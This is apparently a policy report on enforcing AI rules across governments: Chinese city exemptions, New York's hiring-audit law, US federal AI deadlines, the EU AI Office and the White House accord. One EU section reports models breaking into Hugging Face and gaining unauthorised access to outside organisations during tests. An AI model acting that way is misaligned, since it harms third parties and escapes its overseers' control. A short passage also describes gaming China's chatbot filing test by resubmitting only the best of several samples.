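Shenzhen, the technology centre next to Hong Kong, is a special economic zone. Since 1992 its legislature has been allowed to depart from details of national law within the zone, as long as it respects the basic principles. It used this freedom cautiously in the city's AI regulation, in force since November 1, 2022. A company may test or pilot a low-risk AI product that no national or local standard covers yet, if the product meets advanced international standards. High-risk uses still require an assessment in advance.

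Shanghai's AI regulation took effect a month earlier, on October 1, 2022. It lets city departments draw up lists of minor violations by AI companies that they will not punish. Officials can use criticism, guidance and meetings with managers instead. Shanghai passed this as an ordinary local regulation, which may not contradict national law. It had little need to contradict it, because it was applying to AI companies a general principle already in China's Administrative Penalty Law, which says that authorities shall not punish a minor violation that the offender corrects in time and that causes no harm.

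The central government had invited such experiments. In 2019 the science ministry named both cities national pilot zones for AI, which it expected to test policies as well as technology. Both regulations also had to be filed with the national legislature's Standing Committee, which can annul local rules but has apparently not annulled these. In the United States, Colorado could pass a law that federal officials disliked and defend it in court, but a Chinese city's exception lasts only as long as Beijing accepts it, so its survival for four years is a sign of consent.

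A local exception can become national policy. In August 2022 Shenzhen allowed cars without a human driver on designated roads and settled who was liable for accidents, although national traffic law assumed that every car had a driver. In November 2023 four national ministries started a pilot programme for highly automated vehicles.

The exceptions are much less useful to chatbot companies, which must still complete the CAC's filing or registration. A CAC rule does not automatically outrank a Shanghai regulation. If the two conflicted, the State Council could choose the Shanghai regulation itself, but if it favoured the CAC rule it would have to ask the Standing Committee to decide. But the city's cyberspace office answers to the CAC and has little reason to provoke such a dispute. It penalised three unregistered AI services in its 2025 drive, so it evidently did not always excuse failure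 to register.

Both cities also decide much of what counts as low-risk or minor, which lets them favour their own companies without contradicting a national rule. A list of violations that go unpunished protects safety only if companies correct their mistakes, and there seem to be no published figures on how many AI companies received leniency or broke the same rule again.

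## What happens in cities and public agencies

People such as recruiters with ranking tools or border officers with face-matching apps ultimately have to apply AI rules to particular systems. One example is New York City's law on hiring software, which both researchers and state auditors have examined. US federal agencies and British councils use AI in their own work, so they are examples of governments that have to comply with the rules themselves.

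### New York City's law on hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, adopted in late 2021, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. It covers employers that use automated tools to help decide whom to hire or promote. An independent auditor must test the tool every year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection wrote the detailed rules, postponed the start twice and began enforcing the law in July 2023. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

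The audit compares how often a tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the impact ratio for women is 35 ÷ 50 = 0.7. Under a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 may indicate discrimination. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but does not forbid a low one. Its drafters expected applicants to avoid biased tools and employers to then buy fairer ones.

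*Null Compliance* (2024) examined how much of this information an applicant could find. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. After checking the results and asking employers for corrections, the researchers had audits from 18 employers and notices from 13. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, they had audits from 14 and notices from 12.

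The 95% of employers may not all have broken the law. Some probably used no such tool, and others may have sent notices only to people who applied, which the students did not do. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law did not cover them. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders cannot tell a violation from an exemption. The sample also came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it is a poor guide to warehouses or shops.

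The department's interpretation of the law lets employers exempt themselves. The statute covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The department's rules narrow this to employers that rely on the tool's output alone, give it more weight than any other criterion, or use it to overrule a different conclusion. If one company gives a software score 36% of the weight and an interview 34%, and a competitor using the same software reverses those weights, only the first company needs an audit. Applicants cannot see the weights at either company.

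The published audits looked very good, with only nine of their 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But in a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market, if not most, fall below that level, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then not published it. Withholding a bad result can be cheaper than publishing it, because a single violation costs at most $547,500 a year, while a low ratio could become evidence in a much larger discrimination case.

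*City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (Columbia News Service, 2024) reported that some employers had stopped using the tools because of the law, even without enforcement. It is unclear whether this helped applicants, since human recruiters can be biased too and nobody has to audit them.

### How the city looked for violations

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review that called the department's first two years of enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 hotline never reached the department. An operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer.

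The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, but the auditors found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* adds that these companies came from lists of employers that had already published an audit. The department had therefore checked only companies that had done at least part of what the law required. In the student study, 373 of 391 employers had published no audit.

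Reliance on complaints made this worse. Applicants normally learn from the notice that an employer used a tool, so an employer that illegally sends no notice is unlikely to face a complaint. The department responded to the audit by saying there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but a low number of complaints is weak evidence of compliance if most callers cannot get through. Officials can also look for violations themselves, as Shanghai's cyberspace office does in its enforcement drives.

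*Null Compliance* concluded that the law gave the department no power to investigate proactively, while the comptroller's auditors concluded that it could act without a complaint. The department defended its approach by citing limited resources, which suggests that it accepted the auditors' reading.

Lack of expertise was part of the problem, but the department did not consult New York's Office of Technology and Innovation, which could have helped to check the audits' statistics. The department has now promised to do so. It accepted ten of the auditors' 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It refused to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a way of finding violations without them, or to fully investigate the potential violations that the auditors had found. Studying the complaints would cost little, so a tight budget is a poor explanation for refusing to do it.

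Since January 2026, under a new mayor and commissioner, the same department has been much more aggressive in its enforcement. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) describes a settlement of more than $5 million with food delivery platforms and a judgment with over $2.2 million in penalties against an employment agency. The law firm's account of the department's priorities covers hidden fees, subscriptions and workers' pay, but not hiring software, which Local Law 144 regulates. Prioritizing unpaid wages is defensible for a department with limited staff, but enforcement of Local Law 144 still depends on the department choosing to pursue it.

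New York City also supervises its own AI tools loosely. City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) reports that city agencies decide for themselves which tools to report, and that some risk assessments are voluntary. The city council ordered the city to set up an Office of Algorithmic Accountability by June 2026. As of July the city had budgeted six posts for the office, but by late August had announced nothing further.

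### Federal agencies and the April 2026 deadline

The US federal government gives its own agencies binding instructions on AI. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which is the White House budget office, issued one of these in April 2025 as memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). The memorandum mainly promotes faster adoption. It also sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on matters such as people's rights, safety or access to credit and jobs. For each such use, an agency must:

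- test the system before deploying it;
- write an impact assessment and have someone outside the development team review it;
- monitor the system for harm;
- train the staff who operate it;
- provide suitable human oversight;
- offer affected people a human review and an appeal, where appropriate;
- let users and the public give feedback.

Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to document these practices or stop using the system. Small, short pilots were exempt. An agency's chief AI officer could waive a practice, and officials could decide in writing that a use on OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses was not high-impact.

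The trade publication FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* gives a mixed picture:

| Agency | Position in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the safeguards for 90 high-impact uses; retired four others or returned them to development |
| Labor | One high-impact use; paused or ended uses that fell short |
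| NASA | One high-impact use, with monitoring plans and independent review unfinished |
| State | Retired one high-impact use; gave no information on appeals for the other two |
| Energy | Relabelled two uses of Microsoft's Copilot as not high-impact |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Relabelled one use; another did not yet meet all requirements |
| General Services Administration | Published a list without risk levels |
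| Homeland Security, Justice, Commerce, Transportation, Health and Human Services | No updated list |

The result looks better when measured by number of systems, because most of the government's high-impact uses belong to Veterans Affairs. But agencies report the information in these lists themselves. NASA told FedScoop that its system had the proper guardrails, while its list showed two of them as unfinished.

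Agencies hardly used waivers. FedScoop described only one in effect, at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Agencies much more often decided that a use presumed to be high-impact was not. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports about 3,600 uses across the government, of which 12% were high-impact. Agencies had ruled out another 110 that were presumed high-impact, roughly one for every four high-impact uses.

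US federal agencies probably prefer deciding that an AI use is not high-impact to granting a waiver because it takes less paperwork. A chief AI officer has to approve each waiver personally, report it to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) within 30 days and certify it again every year. Deciding that a use is not high-impact removes all seven required practices at once, and OMB receives the full reasoning only if it asks.

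Homeland Security, which has more than 50 high-impact uses, published its updated AI inventory in July, three months late. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), its border agency downgraded an identity tool for travellers without giving a reason and deleted the safeguards it had listed. The immigration enforcement agency, ICE, moved a licence plate reader back to "pilot", although it had been operating since September 2025. ICE also disclosed that a translation tool previously listed as not yet deployed had been live since June 2025.

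ICE retired two high-impact tools, one that had scored immigrants since 2019 on how likely they were to abscond and another that screened résumés. The memorandum was supposed to produce changes like these, but the department did not explain them, so the memorandum may not have been the cause.

In August 2026 the U.S. government's personnel office widened the main exemption. It advised agencies that AI used to evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact if an official independently reviews the data and reasoning before adopting the result, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). New York's rules on hiring software have almost the same gap. In both cases, a tool can influence who gets a job without any required test, as long as a person formally makes the decision.

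The federal exemption is reasonable only if the official's review is real. In October 2026 an IT official at the Agriculture Department called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of staff cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). If other agencies are as short of staff, some will claim the exemption for reviews that nobody has time to do properly.

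Agencies can also misclassify their AI uses without intending to avoid the rules. The Small Business Administration identified no high-impact uses in the spring. In September its inspector general concluded that it needed better classifications, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

### British councils without a binding rule

The UK's AI principles are not law, so local councils receive guidance rather than the kind of instructions given to US federal agencies. For *Fault Lines*, Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 policymakers, practitioners and specialists between June and August 2025, focusing on services for children with special educational needs. They found participants through referrals and their own contacts, and describe the findings as illustrative, not representative.

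Interviewees reported that council staff secretly pasted confidential case notes into public chatbots, although central government had told civil servants never to do this. One said that council networks were gaining more than a thousand ChatGPT users a month. Another described the local policy on responsible use as "long winded full of IT jargon" and placed where few would find it. In one case, a social worker asked Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment, and the summary was quite different from the original. She noticed the difference, but if she had not read the summary, the person might have received the wrong care plan.

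These failures come more from a lack of capacity than a lack of will. People with a digital, data or technology background make up 2% of the local public sector workforce, compared with 6% of the public sector workforce as a whole. Staff with heavy caseloads and little training found their own shortcuts, as Lipsky's account of front-line work would predict. Interviewees also thought councils' caution was making the problem worse, because staff who wait too long for a safe, approved tool will use an unsafe one.

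Making the guidance binding would not be enough. Data protection law already binds every council, and staff were putting children's records into chatbots anyway.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

| Cause | How to recognise it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of capacity | Officials try but finish late or make mistakes, as in British councils | Shared experts, short instructions, approved tools |
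| Lack of will | Officials leave available powers or experts unused, as in New York | Outside audits, published results, a right for individuals to sue |
| Loophole in the text | Everyone follows the text and the risky system stays outside it, as with "principal basis" | A coverage test that outsiders can check |

The causes often occur together, so fixing only one may not be enough. If New York gave its department ten more inspectors, employers could still avoid the rules by saying that the software score counted slightly less than the interview. Closing that loophole without adding inspectors would bring in many more audits, which the department would probably misread.

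Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, told FedScoop that it is much easier to establish whether AI is part of a decision than whether it is the principal basis for it. A rule covering any AI that plays a part in a decision would also cover many harmless tools. A city could limit the burden by requiring every employer to declare any software that scores applicants and to explain any exemption it claims, so that failing to do either would be a violation. Federal agencies already have a similar duty to explain, and the downgrades at Homeland Security suggest that it works only if a missing explanation cancels the exemption.

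More expertise is not always enough when the safeguards don't suit the tool. In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, Relins and Birks (2026) use British policing to argue that the usual safeguards assume a tool with one defined task. An auditor can count how often a face-matching system is wrong, but a chatbot's written analysis of a case has no single correct answer to check it against. Similarly, New York's law applies to tools that produce a "simplified output" such as a score or ranking, so a chatbot's free-text summary of a candidate arguably falls outside it.

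Relins and Birks want police forces to pause operational use of general-purpose AI until a national body has produced adequate evidence. They base this on argument rather than experiment, and a pause would be hard to enforce on staff who already use chatbots in secret. But a national testing body would at least spare local forces from having to find experts they cannot afford.

State laws on frontier developers avoid much of this trouble, because a company cannot escape their computing and revenue thresholds by describing its decisions differently. The laws also bind so few companies that one state office can know them all, and cities don't have to hire examiners. That office still needs people who can judge a developer's safety tests, and, like a city department, it can lack the will to act. The laws also don't govern how a recruiter or council worker later uses a model, so they would not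 have caught the summary that the British social worker happened to read.

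## Rules enforced directly by the central government

A central government can keep some rules from weakening or stalling between levels of government by dealing with companies itself. The EU gave the Commission sole authority over general-purpose AI models, so supervising them does not have to wait for 27 national governments. In 2026 the White House dealt directly with six AI companies, without a law from Congress or help from any state. China has a longer record of central intervention in other fields, including air pollution and accidental deaths, and researchers have measured some of the side effects.

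### The Commission's powers over model providers

Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks such as cyberattacks, loss of control and biological incidents. These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not punish providers for ignoring them.

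Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission can demand information, test models, order providers to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission may request access to a model's source code, its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the infrastructure that hosts it. It can have every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It may also require the provider to switch off logging that would record what the testers did, because a company could use those records to see the test questions and train its model to handle them.

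Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. In urgent cases, it can block a release before opening formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and the evidence at first sight points to a violation. The Commission adopted these procedures only 13 days before its enforcement powers began, but it was ready, unlike most national authorities.

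The European Commission plans to use these powers sparingly. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes private "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as the Commission's "first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where talks are not enough. Dialogue is quick, and engineers may speak more openly when no fine is imminent, but outsiders cannot see what the AI Office asked for or what it let pass. A central authority can therefore weaken a rule without any lower level of government being involved.

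Staff numbers limit how much the Office can check. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the evaluation unit at 36 people in July. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, cites a Commission official for slightly different figures: 145 people in the whole Office, of whom 38 work on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

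With about 36 evaluators, the Office could assign six people to each of six leading developers, leaving nobody for the others. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an organisation that campaigns for strong enforcement, told Soares that the Office should therefore concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. The Office can also appoint outside experts, including members of a 60-person scientific panel, but they must be independent of the providers, and many of the people who know these models best have worked for one.

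### The first requests for information

On August 24, 2026, three weeks after its powers began, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. The date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. A Commission spokesman told MLex that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed the requests in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* but did not name the companies. The requests covered safety, cybersecurity and copyright, and providers of the most advanced models were also asked about their additional duties.

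Direct supervision saved time here. The Commission contacted companies on three continents in a single mailing, while a few weeks earlier Austria still had no bill to set up its authority. Even so, the requests went out 387 days after the duties took effect for providers, including the year without enforcement that legislators had written into the Act.

Mätzler reports that the Office titled its letters "Simple request for information". Under the Act's new rules on AI systems, a company may decline to answer a "simple request", but any answer it gives must be correct. Model providers fall under a different article and do not have that choice. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can fine a provider just for refusing.

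The requests followed a summer of incidents, including one in which OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that by October the Commission was looking into both OpenAI and Anthropic. In Anthropic's case, a model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a blog's summary of the Euronews article, adds that the Office had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient. It is unclear whether the Office sent new requests in October or was still pursuing the ones from August.

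Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers a model that escapes during a test. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. OpenAI could argue that an internal evaluation falls under this exemption. The Commission could reply that an attack on another company's live servers is no longer an internal evaluation. It would have a further argument if one of the models involved was already on sale, and Stan describes one of them, Sol, as OpenAI's flagship. If OpenAI's reading won, the EU would have much the same gap as the three US states whose definition of a safety incident leaves out the Hugging Face hack, and central enforcement could not close it.

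### What the 2026 amendments added

Besides postponing the high-risk duties, the Digital Omnibus made the AI Office much stronger. For the AI systems that it put under the Office's supervision, such as chatbots from the company that trained the model, the European Parliament and Council provided powers that the Act does not give the Office over models:

| Subject | General-purpose models | AI systems that the Office supervises |
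|---|---|---|
| Access | The model, including its weights and hosting infrastructure | The same kinds of documents and source code that national authorities can demand, plus explanations |
| Inspections | Remote or technical evaluation of the model | Officials may enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | The same for most violations, 7% or €35 million for the Act's bans |
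| Daily penalty for not cooperating | None | Up to 5% of average daily turnover |

The daily penalty matters because a company may prefer a fine in three years to an immediate inspection. At 5% of average daily turnover, the penalty for a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion is about €2.7 million a day. By comparison, California's SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation.

The difference between the two columns is odd, since the model is usually the more dangerous part. In practice the same companies often appear in both, so officials investigating OpenAI's chatbot could enter its European offices and ask about the chatbot's safeguards, but they could not inspect a data centre in Texas because their power to inspect stops at the EU's border.

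These central powers still depend in part on national governments. If a company obstructs an inspection, the member state's authority must help, with police if necessary. Where national law requires a judge's permission to enter a building, the AI Office must apply for it. The judge may check that the measure is neither arbitrary nor excessive but may not question whether the inspection is necessary. The Office can also ask a national authority to investigate on its behalf, which is much more useful in Ireland, which has named an authority, than in a country that has not.

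Funding is still a weakness. The Office can charge a company the full cost of supervising it only if the company has broken the rules, and fines go into the EU's general budget. New York's new office will bill large developers whether or not they have broken the rules.

Exclusive authority has another drawback. If the AI Office decides not to act against a chatbot, Germany and France cannot enforce the Act in its place. The Office is also part of the Commission, which promotes European competitiveness and negotiates trade with the United States. Soares reports that after the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under another law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened serious consequences. A foreign government that wants lenient enforcement of the rules on models has to pressure one institution instead of 27.

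### Central targets for clean air

China's campaign for cleaner air is a larger and older test of central enforcement. The State Council's action plan of September 2013 required fine particle pollution to fall by 2017 by about 25% in the region around Beijing, 20% around Shanghai and 15% in the Pearl River Delta. Provinces signed agreements with the central government, and the results counted in their leaders' assessments. According to official figures, pollution fell by almost 40%, 34% and 28% respectively, well beyond the targets.

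Older local figures were less trustworthy. In 2014 Dalia Ghanem and Junjie Zhang published a study of daily pollution reports from Chinese cities between 2001 and 2010. Cities earned credit for "blue sky days", when a pollution index stayed at or below 100. If cities reported honestly, there should be about as many days just above the limit as just below it. In about half of the cities, they found suspiciously few days just above the limit.

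From 2012 China's central government replaced manual reporting of air pollution with automatic monitors that sent readings straight to Beijing. Michael Greenstone, Guojun He, Ruixue Jia and Tong Liu compared reported pollution just before and after each city's switch. Air quality should not change abruptly on the day a new monitor starts, so a sudden jump suggests earlier under-reporting. They found a lasting 35% increase in reported concentrations of PM10, particles up to 10 micrometres across.

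If the new monitors were accurate, the old figures had missed about a quarter of the pollution (35 ÷ 135). A city that cut its real pollution by 20% during the switch would have reported an 8% increase (0.8 × 1.35 = 1.08). Better measurement can make a successful policy look like a failure at first, and a regulator that starts collecting AI incident reports should expect the same effect.

Automatic monitors made cheating harder, but some officials kept doing it. In 2016, staff at a monitoring station in Xi'an stuffed cotton gauze into the equipment to filter the air it sampled. The environment ministry took over more than 1,400 national stations from local governments that year. Even so, people working for the environment bureau in the city of Linfen interfered with six stations more than 100 times in 2017 and 2018, and a court convicted 16 of them.

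### Inspectors from Beijing

In addition to monitors, the central government used environmental inspection teams. The inspections began with a pilot in Hebei, the province around Beijing, at the start of 2016 and had covered all 31 provincial-level governments by the end of 2017. Senior officials, often of ministerial rank, led the teams. Each team stayed for about a month, took complaints directly from residents, questioned local leaders and published its findings. In this first round, the teams received about 135,000 complaints, and more than 18,000 officials were disciplined.

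The complaints let Beijing bypass the local governments, as Downs recommended. The AI Office has opened similar channels, one for public complaints and one for whistleblowers at AI companies. The whistleblower channel will probably matter more for model safety, because outsiders rarely see a skipped safety test.

Central inspections also led local governments to overreact or to pretend to comply. Before inspectors arrived, some closed whole groups of factories, including ones that met the standards, until the ministry banned blanket closures in 2018. Inspectors returning to provinces that year found that some had only pretended to fix their problems. In the winter of 2017, officials in parts of Hebei removed coal heating before gas was available, leaving some homes and schools cold, and the ministry had to allow coal again. The officials feared missing a target, and going too far was safer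 for their careers than falling short.

A month-long inspection works for factories because inspectors can see smoke and waste on site. AI inspectors would have to examine records of past training and tests, which a company or local office can clean up beforehand. The CAC's central campaigns mostly avoid this problem by targeting published content, which officials can check from Beijing.

### Limits on the number of deaths

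In 2017 the economists Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang published a study of China's "death ceilings", a safety target that was easy to count. Since 2004, the central government had given each province annual limits on deaths from several kinds of accidents. Exceeding a limit could harm the promotion prospects of the province's officials. Reported deaths from accidents fell 43%, from about 127,000 in 2005 to about 72,000 in 2012.

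Fisman and Wang compared the number of deaths that each province reported with its ceiling. Many provinces reported a number at or just under the ceiling, and very few reported one just over it. Careful safety work alone would hardly produce this pattern. A province that expects 400 deaths in a category will usually miss that number by about 20 (the square root of 400) in either direction by chance, so some careful provinces should end the year slightly over. Officials might have made a special effort in December, but such a sharp drop just above the ceiling suggests that they also adjusted the figures.

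Some provinces also told city officials that they would not be promoted without meeting safety goals, and reported deaths fell more in these provinces. Fisman and Wang take this as a sign that incentives at two levels reinforce each other. But it could also mean that more officials had a reason to hide deaths, and the province-level totals cannot fully separate the two explanations.

They also checked whether officials who were well below their ceiling reported extra deaths, since fewer deaths one year led to a lower ceiling the next. They found no evidence of this, which suggests that officials manipulated numbers mainly when their careers were in immediate danger.

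### What a numerical AI target would invite

A government could set similar limits for AI, such as a maximum number of serious incidents per province. Officials near the limit could stay under it without making anything safer. They could record a chatbot's harmful advice as a user's mistake, classify an AI agent's break-in as an ordinary cyberattack, or leave an investigation open until the next year. AI incidents are easier to misreport than deaths, because there is usually no body and often no agreement on what caused the harm.

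China's filing test for chatbots requires a score of at least 90% on 1,000 sampled questions. A model with a true rate of 89% would still pass about 17% of the time because of chance variation in the sample. If the company drew five fresh samples and submitted only the best result, its chance of passing would rise to about 60%, even though every answer in its report would be genuine.

The CAC could look for this with Fisman and Wang's method, since it holds the results for more than 1,000 services. A large group of companies just above 90%, with almost none just below, would be a warning sign. It would not prove cheating, because an honest company that scores 88% improves its model and tries again. To tell the difference, the CAC could draw new questions itself and retest the companies near the threshold. Most companies that had improved their models would pass again, while many that had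 been lucky would fail.

Compliance with a rule can also be measured without rewarding low numbers. A duty to report every incident within 72 hours is easy to check, and it gives companies no reason to hide incidents if they are penalized for reporting late and not for reporting often. The death ceilings did give officials a reason to hide deaths, because they tied careers to the total. Regulators still know little about how often AI systems fail, so honest reports are probably more useful than a falling count.

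### How central control changed Chinese policy

Central control has effects besides manipulated figures. Luo, Wang and Yang (2025), in *Laboratories of Autocracy*, collected 3.7 million Chinese policy documents and government work reports. They took the names of specific policies, such as "river chief scheme", from the 2004 to 2020 reports of prefectures, the level of government below the province, and dropped slogans such as "Promoting Environmental Protection". They then searched all the documents to find which government used each name first and which governments adopted it later. This gave them 115,679 distinct policies.

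| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Policies that began with a local government | 94,685 (82%) |
| Local policies that the centre later promoted or tested nationally | 24,322 (26% of local ones) |
| Local policies that no other place adopted | 29,957 (32% of local ones) |
| Reach of a central policy within three years | 15.7 of 333 prefectures on average |
| Reach of a local policy within three years | 3.8 other places on average |
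| Time until half of a policy's eventual adopters had it | 5.4 years on average |
| Similarity between a central text and its local versions (0 to 1) | 0.14 on average |

The 82% figure counts every policy name equally, so a petrochemical cluster in Guangdong weighs as much as free schooling for rural children across China. Local governments may also rename an existing policy to get credit for it. Luo and colleagues' main findings held when they merged similar policies, split broad ones by field or took names from document titles instead. The similarity score compares wording, so it cannot show how much of a policy's content provinces kept.

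China moves its local leaders from place to place, which let Luo and colleagues separate the effect of a leader from that of a prefecture. They found that leaders explained five times as much of the variation in local innovation as prefectures did. When a leader left, the spread of policies begun under them slowed by 42% and did not recover. Leaders competing for the same promotions also copied each other slightly less.

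Policymaking in China has become much more centralised since 2013. The share of local governments' policies that came from the central government rose by 40%. Local governments also became nearly three times as likely to adopt a central policy, and they copied more than twice as much of its detail. Luo and colleagues attribute this mainly to promotions, which officials used to earn by starting new policies and now earn by carrying out central ones.

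Luo and colleagues measured how well an industrial policy suited a place by the place's existing supply chains and by where private companies had already chosen to invest. Policies that local governments started or adopted without central involvement fitted better than central ones, and better-fitting policies did more to increase output, patents and exports. Centralisation reduced the harm from rivalry between officials, but by a rough calculation the losses from poor fit were larger than this gain.

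### Does the cost apply to safety rules?

Most of Luo and colleagues' findings probably do not apply to rules on the most capable models. An industrial policy can fail because a city has no suppliers for the chosen industry, but a model that can help someone make a biological weapon is equally dangerous in Ningxia and Shanghai, and a local exception would expose people everywhere else. Luo and colleagues say their evidence is only suggestive on harm that crosses local borders and on national security, which are the best reasons for central AI rules. Their data also end in 2020, before China's first binding AI rule took effect.

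The drawback of direct central enforcement is more likely to matter for rules about how people use AI. Suppose a national rule required a specialist doctor to review every AI diagnosis. A hospital in Shanghai could comply easily, but a county hospital without a specialist would have to stop using the tool or pretend that one had reviewed its diagnoses. Local officials would know this before the rule was written, but they have little reason to object in a system that rewards obedience.

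Centralisation can also reduce the number of safety ideas that anyone tries. Shenzhen's rules on driverless cars came before the national pilot programme. A provincial official today might have a good idea for testing AI agents, but would have little reason to risk developing it if promotion depends on carrying out central orders. Centralisation also has a safety benefit, since provinces that copy central details more closely should preserve more of a national mandate. Closer copying can still be incomplete, as in Chongqing's selective version of AI Plus.

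### The White House accord

The US federal government deals directly with AI companies through an accord that six of them signed at the White House on September 29, 2026. The administration then put the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer protection agency, in charge of a task force, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). The task force adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*).

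The accord had no deadlines at first, according to Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. The task force and the companies set them on December 3, and The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, gives the details:

| Date | What the companies are to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
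| December 31, 2026 | Announce a process for controls that keep models from accessing systems in unexpected ways |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for these controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee review compliance with the accord |

The accord saved time mainly before it was signed, because no legislature had to debate it. Its first deadline comes 93 days after the signing, almost exactly as long as California's SB 53 took to come into force. The accord should also produce outside auditors a year before the Illinois law requires them.

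Illinois will require finished audits, while the first federal deadline only requires the companies to hire someone. A company could meet the federal deadline by signing a short contract for a narrow task on December 31.

The accord is voluntary but can still carry some force. Six competitors signed, so each can see whether the others keep their word, and none has to bear the burden alone. Missing a deadline would also annoy an administration that buys AI systems and decides on chip exports and merger reviews. But that pressure depends on what the president wants at the time, and it can push a company towards political favours as easily as towards safety. The accord also does not cover developers that did not sign.

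Existing law could make some of the promises enforceable. The FTC can act against deceptive business practices and has done so against companies that broke their public promises about privacy. It could try the same with a company that announces an auditor it never hired, although it would have to show that the claim misled consumers about something that mattered to them. In California, if a company copies its accord commitments into the safety framework that SB 53 makes it publish, breaking them becomes a violation of state law. This gives companies a reason to keep the commitments out of the framework.

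## Delay compared with the speed of AI progress

The EU's duties for high-risk AI uses will start 1,267 days after the AI Act's adoption, more than 13 times as long as the White House accord gave companies before its first deadline. How much that difference matters depends on how much AI changes in the meantime.

### Three dates for each rule

In this table, enforcement means the first known use of a formal power against a company, such as a subpoena, an order or a fine.

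| Rule | Adopted | Duties first bind | First enforcement | Days from adoption to binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk uses such as hiring | June 13, 2024 | December 2, 2027 (originally August 2, 2026) | Not yet possible | 1,267 |
| China's rules on AI companions | April 10, 2026 | July 15, 2026 | None reported | 96 |
| California SB 53 | September 29, 2025 | January 1, 2026 | Subpoena to OpenAI, September 2026, possibly under other laws too | 94 |
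| New York RAISE Act | December 19, 2025 | January 1, 2027 | Not yet possible | 378 |
| Colorado, 2024 act | May 17, 2024 | Never | Never | None |
| Colorado, 2026 replacement | May 14, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Not yet possible | 232 |
| White House accord | September 29, 2026 | December 31, 2026 (voluntary) | No authority enforces it | 93 |

Colorado's 2024 act has no measurable lag because it never bound anyone. The state will have had no rule in force for the 959 days between the act's signing and the start of its replacement.

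The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply to companies 415 days after adoption. The AI Office first enforced them 387 days later, when it sent formal requests for information.

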